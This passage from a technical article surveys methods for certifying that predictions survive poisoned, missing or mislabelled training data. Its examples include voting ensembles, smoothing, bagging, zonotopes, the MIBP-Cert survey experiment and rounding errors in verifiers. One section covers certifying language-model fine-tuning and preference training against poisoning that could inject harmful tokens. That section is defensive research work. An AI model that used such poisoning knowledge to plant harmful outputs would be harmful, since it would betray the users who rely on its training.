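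Splitting may not be worthwhile for a learner that already has a good certificate. On handwritten ones and sevens, a single regression model had a certified accuracy of about 80% at a budget where the certified accuracy of its best ensemble was zero. The per-model counts in these experiments come from ScaLabelCert, so they share its weakness at finite width. The paper also tests finite networks, using interval bounds to get the counts, and again finds gains when the number of parts is small or moderate.

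### Random changes to the data

Randomised smoothing also trains many models, but each on a randomly altered copy of the whole dataset. With two classes, for example, the procedure might flip each label with probability 0.4 before training. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that a model trained this way is most likely to choose.

Changing one recorded label makes any particular noisy copy at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. Changing r labels can therefore multiply the losing class's probability by at most 1.5ʳ. The certifier estimates that class's original probability by training models on noisy copies. If all 1,000 models choose A, the probability of B is at most 0.0069, with 99.9% confidence. The prediction is safe against ten changed labels, which could raise this probability to only 0.40, but not against eleven, which could raise it past 0.5 to 0.60.

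Categorical answers work the same way. If the procedure keeps each answer with probability 0.6 and switches it to each of the four other options with probability 0.1, changing one answer multiplies the probability of any noisy copy by at most 6. After the same unanimous vote, two changed answers could raise the probability of B to 0.25 and three could raise it above one half, so the certificate covers two changes. The noise produces only valid answers, and the certifier never has to consider a respondent who gave several answers or none. More noise lets the certificate cover more changes but makes the models less accurate.

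These calculations are simple bounds, and sharper bounds certify more changes. But a certificate based on sampling always has some chance of being false, here 0.1%, so it isn't strictly sound. Linear classifiers don't need sampling. Levine and Feizi explain that Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated the outcome of the random flips directly, which gave deterministic certificates. On MNIST, however, the linear classifier was less than 60% accurate, and most test images had no certificate against even 200 flips.

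Bagging leaves the records intact and randomises which ones each model trains on. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses this long-established technique to certify predictions. Suppose each model draws 100 records, with replacement, from a dataset of 10,000, and 67 of the records are wrong in any way. A model misses all 67 with probability 0.9933¹⁰⁰ = 0.51. If 1,000 models all predicted A, A would keep a probability just above one half even if every model that drew a wrong record changed its prediction. Bagging's certificates are probabilistic, and Levine and Feizi report that its median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than their own.

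BagFlip combines bagging with smoothing. It draws a random sample of records for each model, then randomly flips features and labels within the sample. A wrong record affects a model only if it is in that model's sample, and the flipping further limits its effect if only a few of its entries are wrong. BagFlip therefore suits discrete features with a few errors in a small share of the records. It does poorly when every feature may be slightly wrong, as the earlier comparison with FullCert showed.

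### Running a tree learner on all datasets at once

Decision tree learners work with counts, so decision trees don't need an ensemble. To choose a question such as "is the test score at most 3?", the learner counts the examples of each class on each side and picks the question that separates the classes best. Meyer and colleagues run this procedure on all permitted datasets at once by replacing each count with an interval.

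In the hiring example, five applicants scored above 3 and four of them were hired. If one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected, the share hired on that branch lies between 4/5 and 5/5. If instead one record of any kind may be missing from the branch, the share lies between 4/6 and 5/6. Both ranges are above one half. The certifier also keeps every question that could be best on some permitted dataset, and certifies a prediction only if all the resulting trees agree.

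This works particularly well for missing records. A missing record could have had any features, so there may be infinitely many possible datasets, but the counts on a branch change by at most the number of missing records. These experiments don't address missing answers within a record, which are a different problem.

The table gives the share of test predictions certified when the stated percentage of the training set may be affected. The group rules are "Black people with a positive label" for COMPAS and "women with a negative label" for Adult Income.

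| Dataset and suspected error | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, anyone missing | 81.9% | 45.3% | 9.2% |
| COMPAS, only the group missing | 89.0% | 52.9% | 42.3% |
| COMPAS, any label wrong | 71.5% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS, only the group's labels wrong | 81.9% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Adult Income, anyone missing | 86.9% | 60.9% | out of memory |
| Adult Income, only the group missing | 97.2% | 73.0% | 31.6% |
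| Adult Income, any label wrong | 72.9% | 34.8% | out of memory |
| Adult Income, only the group's labels wrong | 97.0% | 71.0% | 25.8% |

The trees were shallow, but some runs still exceeded 96 gigabytes of memory. Trees for COMPAS had one level of questions and 64% accuracy, and trees for Adult Income had two levels and 83% accuracy.

The certificates also differed between groups of people. When any 0.4% of the COMPAS labels could be wrong, Meyer and colleagues certified 50.4% of predictions for White women and none for Black people. A random search for permitted datasets that change a prediction also found more of them for Black people, which suggests that much of the gap is real, although the method is sound but not exact and loose bounds could explain some of it. The gap nearly disappeared under a different rule, in which only White people's negative labels could be wrong.

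### Shapes that keep numbers linked

For linear models, a zonotope can recover much of the precision that a box loses. It represents each uncertain number as a linear formula in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the two-weight model with a doubtful label, the formulas for both weights contain the same unknown label, which cancels out of the test score. The zonotope therefore certifies the prediction that the box could not.

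Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, apply zonotopes to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. When features are uncertain, training multiplies unknowns together, and a zonotope has no room for products. For example,

(2 + a)(3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab,

and the certifier has to replace ab with a new unknown c, which loses its link to a and b. The number of terms also grows exponentially with the training steps, so the certifier must keep merging them. Careless merging can make the zonotope grow without limit, even when all the possible optimal models lie in a small region. Zhu and colleagues found a way of merging that provably settles, and they compute the final zonotope directly from equations instead of simulating the steps. The result contains every optimal ridge model, so the learner stays as it is.

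They tested this system, Zorro, on fuel consumption for 392 cars and medical charges for 1,338 people. They counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the label range for the cars and 0.8% for the charges. When some labels had large errors, Zorro certified every prediction, while interval arithmetic failed to certify most. However, when only labels are uncertain, the sorting method from the previous section is exact and can enforce a budget, because ridge predictions are linear in the labels. Zonotopes are more useful when features are uncertain. Zorro certified fewer predictions when the cars' weights were uncertain, and its bounds became looser as the errors grew.

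A zonotope cannot represent a set of separate points. It is convex, so it includes every value between two permitted ones, and it is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match even the triangle formed by three one-hot answers. A parallelogram with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has a fourth corner at (1, 1, −1), which no respondent could give. A zonotope also cannot limit how many of the doubtful entries are wrong. The certificates remain sound, but the extra points can make some of them impossible to obtain.

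### Text from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) train models on separate parts of the data and let them vote on every token. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that altered data changes no token, from validity, which guarantees that altered data cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

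Validity is often much easier to certify than stability. Suppose 100 models give 40 votes to token A, 35 to B, 5 to a harmful token H and the rest to scattered alternatives. Three switched votes can put B ahead of A, so the output is stable against only two changes. To win, H must overtake both A and B. If 22 votes switch from A and B to H, H has 27 and A and B have 53 between them, so at least one of them has 27 or more. If ties go against H, it needs a 23rd switch to win.

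Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula gives 27 here, which is the number of votes H ends up with. The number of changes is 22, because H already had five votes. If their experiments used the formula as printed, the certificates are too large wherever the harmful token started with votes.

Their largest test used an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median answer was certified not to switch to another valid tool call if up to 249 training examples, about 0.5% of the data, were altered. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

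They also certified training on human preferences between answers, using 20 parts and models with one to four billion parameters. With one altered example, the text certified as stable averaged about six tokens, or about eight with a second round of voting between the two leading tokens. With nine altered examples, it averaged half a token or less under the plain vote. Specified harmful responses stayed blocked for longer, about 20 to 25 tokens with one altered example and eight or nine tokens with nine altered examples.

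To certify several prompts at once, Ghitu and Wicker do use a mixed-integer program, but its variables describe votes rather than training steps. The program bounds how many of the prompts one set of altered examples can affect, so the guarantee applies to the prompts collectively and not to each one.

All of these certificates concern fine-tuning or preference data and assume the original pretraining was clean. A validity certificate also covers only the exact phrases listed in advance, so it does not rule out a harmful paraphrase.

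### Choosing a method

An integer program is still the natural choice when the model has to remain a single small network and the rules link one change to another. In other cases, one of these methods may certify more or need less computation:

| Method | Changes covered | Model | New learner needed? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over disjoint parts | A limited number of records, changed in any way | Vote of any repeatable learners | Yes | Sound |
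| EnsembleCert | A limited number of label flips | Vote of models with their own certificates | Yes | Sound if each model's certificate is |
| Smoothing by sampling | A limited number of labels or categorical answers | Vote over noisy datasets | Yes | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Smoothing by calculation | A limited number of label flips | Linear classifier | Yes | Sound |
| Bagging | A limited number of records, changed in any way | Vote over random samples | Yes | Holds with a chosen confidence |
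| BagFlip | A few features or labels in a limited number of records | Vote over noisy samples | Yes | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Symbolic tree learning | Missing, false or mislabelled records, by group | Shallow decision tree | No | Sound, not exact |
| Zonotopes | Ranges for chosen labels and features | Ridge regression | No | Sound, not exact for uncertain features |
| Token votes (Ghitu and Wicker) | A limited number of fine-tuning examples | Vote of language models | Yes | Sound if the count excludes the target's existing votes |

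## Reading and checking a certificate: a health survey with missing and biased answers

MIBP-Cert's main test on categorical data uses the National Poll on Healthy Aging, the survey from the first section. Lorenz and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a respondent saw zero or one, two or three, or four or more doctors in a year. They set aside 10% of the 714 respondents for testing and 10% for validation, which left about 570 for training. Each training step used 100 of these.

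They certified the test predictions under three threat models:

- Anyone who declined to rate their mental health could have given any of the five grades.
- Anyone who declined to answer on any of the 14 features could have given any valid answer.
- Anyone whose mental-health grade is above the lowest may have rated themselves one grade too high.

None of these has a budget, so all the doubtful answers may be wrong at once. All three treat the number of doctors as correct.

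### From percentages to people

The published results are percentages, but 10% of 714 is about 71 people, and every percentage matches a whole number of people out of 71.

| Threat model | Certification rate | Certified accuracy | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data are accurate | 100% | 56.3% | 40 | 31 | 0 |
| Missing mental-health answers | 98.6% | 56.3% | 40 | 30 | 1 |
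| All missing answers | 95.8% | 53.5% | 38 | 30 | 3 |
| Over-reported mental health | 91.5% | 50.7% | 36 | 29 | 6 |

For the survey, Lorenz and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of certified predictions that are correct, but earlier in the paper they define it as a share of all test points. The survey figures must use the earlier definition. If 70 predictions are certified, 39 correct ones would give 55.7% and 40 would give 57.1%, so neither matches the 56.3% in the paper, whereas 40 out of all 71 test points does.

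Among certified predictions, accuracy is 57.1%, 55.9% and 55.4% under the three threat models. The network's overall accuracy is 56.3%, so a certified prediction is about as likely to be right as any other.

The rates are also only rough estimates for a wider population, because they come from 71 test points. For over-reporting, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 96%.

### Comparison with always guessing the commonest class

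In the full dataset, 372 of the 714 respondents saw two or three doctors. Always predicting that class would be right 52.1% of the time, or for about 37 of the 71 people in the test set if it has the same mix. The network was right for 40. This three-person gap is smaller than the standard error of about four, so the test set is too small to show that the network learned anything useful from the answers.

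A rule that always predicts "two or three" would also have a certification rate of 100%, because no change to the training answers can affect it. Its certified accuracy would be about 52%, higher than the network's 50.7% under over-reporting. A high certification rate is impressive only if the model's predictions vary from person to person. A count of how often the network predicts each class would show whether they do, but the published results don't include one.

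### What the uncertified predictions show

The experiment doesn't establish Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that in 8.5% of cases, optimistic self-assessment "can alter the model's prediction", because MIBP-Cert is not exact. The number of people whose prediction can change is between zero and six.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the exact description of the answers helped, because the paper reports no interval run on a box around the same changes. The box might have certified most of the same people, especially under the first threat model, where few answers are in doubt. Only three of the first 284 respondents in the file declined to rate their mental health. At that rate, the training set contains about six refusals, with five possible ratings each, which allow 5⁶ = 15,625 completed datasets. Retraining on each of them would give an exact result for every test point without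 a solver.

Over-reporting, by contrast, puts hundreds of answers in doubt. Enumeration is infeasible with that many, so this threat model is a better test of MIBP-Cert.

### Comparing the rules with the data file

The data file and its documentation raise three questions about whether these rules cover the errors that they were meant to cover.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset has no missing values because its preparers removed respondents with missing responses. But the file uses −1 for "refused", and the experiment presumably treats those answers as missing. Five of the first 100 respondents also have the value 6 for dental health, which the documentation doesn't list for that question. If 6 also stands for a missing answer, the second threat model should let those answers vary too.

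The direction of the over-reporting rule also needs checking. The rule allows the true grade behind a reported grade k to be k − 1, which Lorenz and colleagues call the next worse value. In the file, however, 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "poor", so k − 1 is the next better grade unless they reversed the numbering first. Without that reversal, the rule would describe people who understated their health. Of the first 100 respondents, 38 rated their mental health as excellent, none as poor, and one refused, so the rule would let 99 answers vary if the numbering was reversed but only 61 if it was not.

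The rules for missing answers replace every refusal with a valid answer, so T(D) doesn't contain the recorded file. The certificate guarantees that all completed datasets lead to the same prediction, but a model that treats "refused" as its own category might predict something else.

### Checking the bounds by retraining

An error in the certifier's code can produce false certificates without warning. The simplest test is to choose a permitted dataset, train on it with the same initial parameters, batches and number of steps, and compare the parameters with the bounds after each step. The certifier is unsound if a parameter falls outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain, or if a certified prediction changes.

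If 1,000 randomly chosen datasets pass this test, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of datasets drawn in the same way would fail it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random draws rarely produce extreme datasets. If 570 people may have overstated their health and a coin toss decides for each one, almost every draw changes between 240 and 330 answers. The test therefore never includes anything close to the dataset in which everyone overstated, or the one in which only people with four or more doctors did. It is better to include such one-sided datasets deliberately. The solver can supply more of them, because each optimisation also returns a dataset that comes close to one of the limits for that step.

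For an uncertified prediction, we look for a permitted dataset that changes it. A simple version of the earlier local search changes one answer at a time, retrains the model, and keeps the change if it reduces the predicted class's lead over a rival class. If this search changed four of the six uncertified predictions under over-reporting, between 65 and 67 predictions would be stable, and MIBP-Cert would have missed at most two of them.

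A reduced problem allows a complete comparison. Let only ten respondents' answers vary by one grade and keep the rest fixed, which leaves 1,024 datasets. Train on each of them and record the lowest and highest value of every parameter. MIBP-Cert's limits should then compare as follows, provided that the program encodes the loss exactly:

| MIBP-Cert's limits | After one step | After several steps |
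|---|---|---|
| Narrower than enumeration | Error: a permitted dataset is missing | Error: a permitted dataset is missing |
| Equal | Expected | Possible |
| Wider | Rules too loose, or the solver ran out of time | Expected |

A big-M constant that is too small would show up in the first row.

A naive Bayes classifier is another useful comparison because it is a simpler model for which the exact answer is easy to compute. It scores each class by multiplying the class's share of the training records by the shares of the class's records that match each of the test person's answers. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether missing training values could change the classifier's predictions.

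An example with one feature shows why this is easier. Suppose two classes have 20 respondents each. In class A, 12 gave the same answer as the test person and one refused. In class B, nine gave that answer and two refused. The share for A is at least 12/20 and the share for B is at most 11/20, so A has the larger share however the refusals are filled in. Each refusal affects only the count for its own class, so A's lowest share and B's highest share can occur together. This comparison would not check MIBP-Cert's output, because the model is different, but it would show how much the refusals in the survey matter to a standard classifier.

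### Checking the solver's output

If each valid answer in the documentation has its own one-hot entry, the survey network has 43 inputs and about 940 parameters. Each training step then requires almost 1,900 optimisations, and the certificate depends on all of them.

A reader should check that the certifier stored the dual bound from each optimisation and not the incumbent. Otherwise the next step may start from a box that leaves out models training can produce. The two values can differ even when the solver reports an optimal solution, because Gurobi by default stops when they are within 0.01% of each other.

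In Lorenz and colleagues' algorithm, a class wins the final prediction if its score minus each rival's score is at least zero for all parameters in the box. The difference should have to be strictly greater than zero, because a minimum of exactly zero means that some parameters in the box give a tie. A minimum of 0.0000001 would pass this stricter test, but it is smaller than the solver's tolerances and proves little. The paper names the solver version, Gurobi 10.0.1, but reports no gaps, tolerances or winning margins for the survey, so readers can't tell how many certificates were this close.

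### When rounding breaks a proof

Certificates usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

Errors of this kind have led an exact verifier to certify false statements about trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied MIPVerify, a test-time verifier that also uses Gurobi. They found images for which MIPVerify certified that no permitted change could alter the predicted class. They then found permitted changes that did alter it when the network ran in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The starting images had a certified margin of almost zero, so rounding was enough to change the result.

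Jia and Rinard also compared five ways of computing the same network layer, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The rounding errors differed, so a proof would have to account for the particular software and hardware in use. They constructed networks for which CROWN, the linear bounding method mentioned earlier, gave wrong results, so the problem isn't limited to exact verifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that certificates based on how fast a network's output can change may also fail in floating point, where both the network and the certifier introduce rounding errors.

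Training can magnify these errors. The slope of the hinge loss jumps from −y to 0 when the label times the score passes 1. If this product is exactly 0.9999999 but the computer gets 1.0000001, the record drops out of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 100, this can shift a weight by 0.001, thousands of times the original error. A certifier can allow for this by accepting either slope whenever the product is close enough to 1 that rounding could push it across.

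Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier has to model rounding accurately or conservatively, and that adjusting its settings cannot solve the problem. Interval certifiers can do this with little extra computation by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Accounting for rounding is harder in mixed-integer solvers. Some can produce a proof that a separate program checks in exact arithmetic, but those proofs cover linear constraints, and MIBP-Cert's programs contain products of unknowns. A user can also require a minimum winning margin, which makes errors less likely but proves the result only if someone has shown that rounding error can't exceed that margin. Another option is a quantised network, which avoids floating point by computing with whole numbers.

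### Another seed, order or stopping time

MIBP-Cert and the other certifiers of gradient training assume fixed initial parameters and a fixed data order, so each guarantee applies to one random seed, as Sosnin and colleagues point out. Training with another seed can give the opposite prediction, even if both predictions are certified.

For example, the two-weight model from the first section started from weights (0.3, 0.2) and scored the test input (1, −1) at 0.1 whether or not the training label was wrong. If the weights start at (0.2, 0.3) instead, one training step gives (0.3, 0.4) with the recorded label and (0.1, 0.2) with the flipped one, and the test score is −0.1 in both cases. Both starting points have valid certificates, but the first certifies class +1 and the second certifies class −1.

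In the survey experiment, the seed may also determine which respondents the network learns from. If each step draws a new random sample of 100 from the 570 training records, about 38% of the records are still unused after five steps. Errors in those records can't affect the model, but a different seed would leave out different respondents.

A user who wants a guarantee for ten seeds can run the certifier once for each and accept a prediction only if all ten runs certify the same class. The user could instead start from a box that contains all the different initial parameters, though the order of the data would still be fixed. MIBP-Cert's bounds remain valid for any starting box, but few predictions may be certified if the box is wide.

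The number of training steps can also depend on the data. Lorenz and colleagues trained until convergence, which they judged on the validation set. On a different version of the survey, the same procedure might stop earlier or later, but the certificate assumes a fixed number of steps. MIBP-Cert already computes parameter bounds after every step, so a user could test each prediction at every plausible stopping point and keep only those certified with the same label at all of them.

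### Errors outside the threat model

Certifying a prediction against two threat models separately doesn't certify it against both at once. Suppose a prediction has a margin of 0.10, and missing answers and overstated grades can each lower it by at most 0.06. The prediction is certified against either kind of error alone, but both together could bring the margin down to −0.02. The survey experiment tests the two kinds of error separately, although the same survey could easily contain both.

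Other plausible errors fall outside all three rules. Respondents may misremember how many doctors they saw or overstate their health by two grades, and people who never took part are missing from the data. The certificate also applies only to the answers the test person gave. If that person overstated their mental health, the prediction for their true answers may be different.

A prediction can also be stable and wrong. Of the 65 predictions that MIBP-Cert certified under over-reporting, 29 were wrong. If someone identified everyone who overstated their mental health, corrected the grades and retrained the model with the same settings, all 29 would still be wrong.
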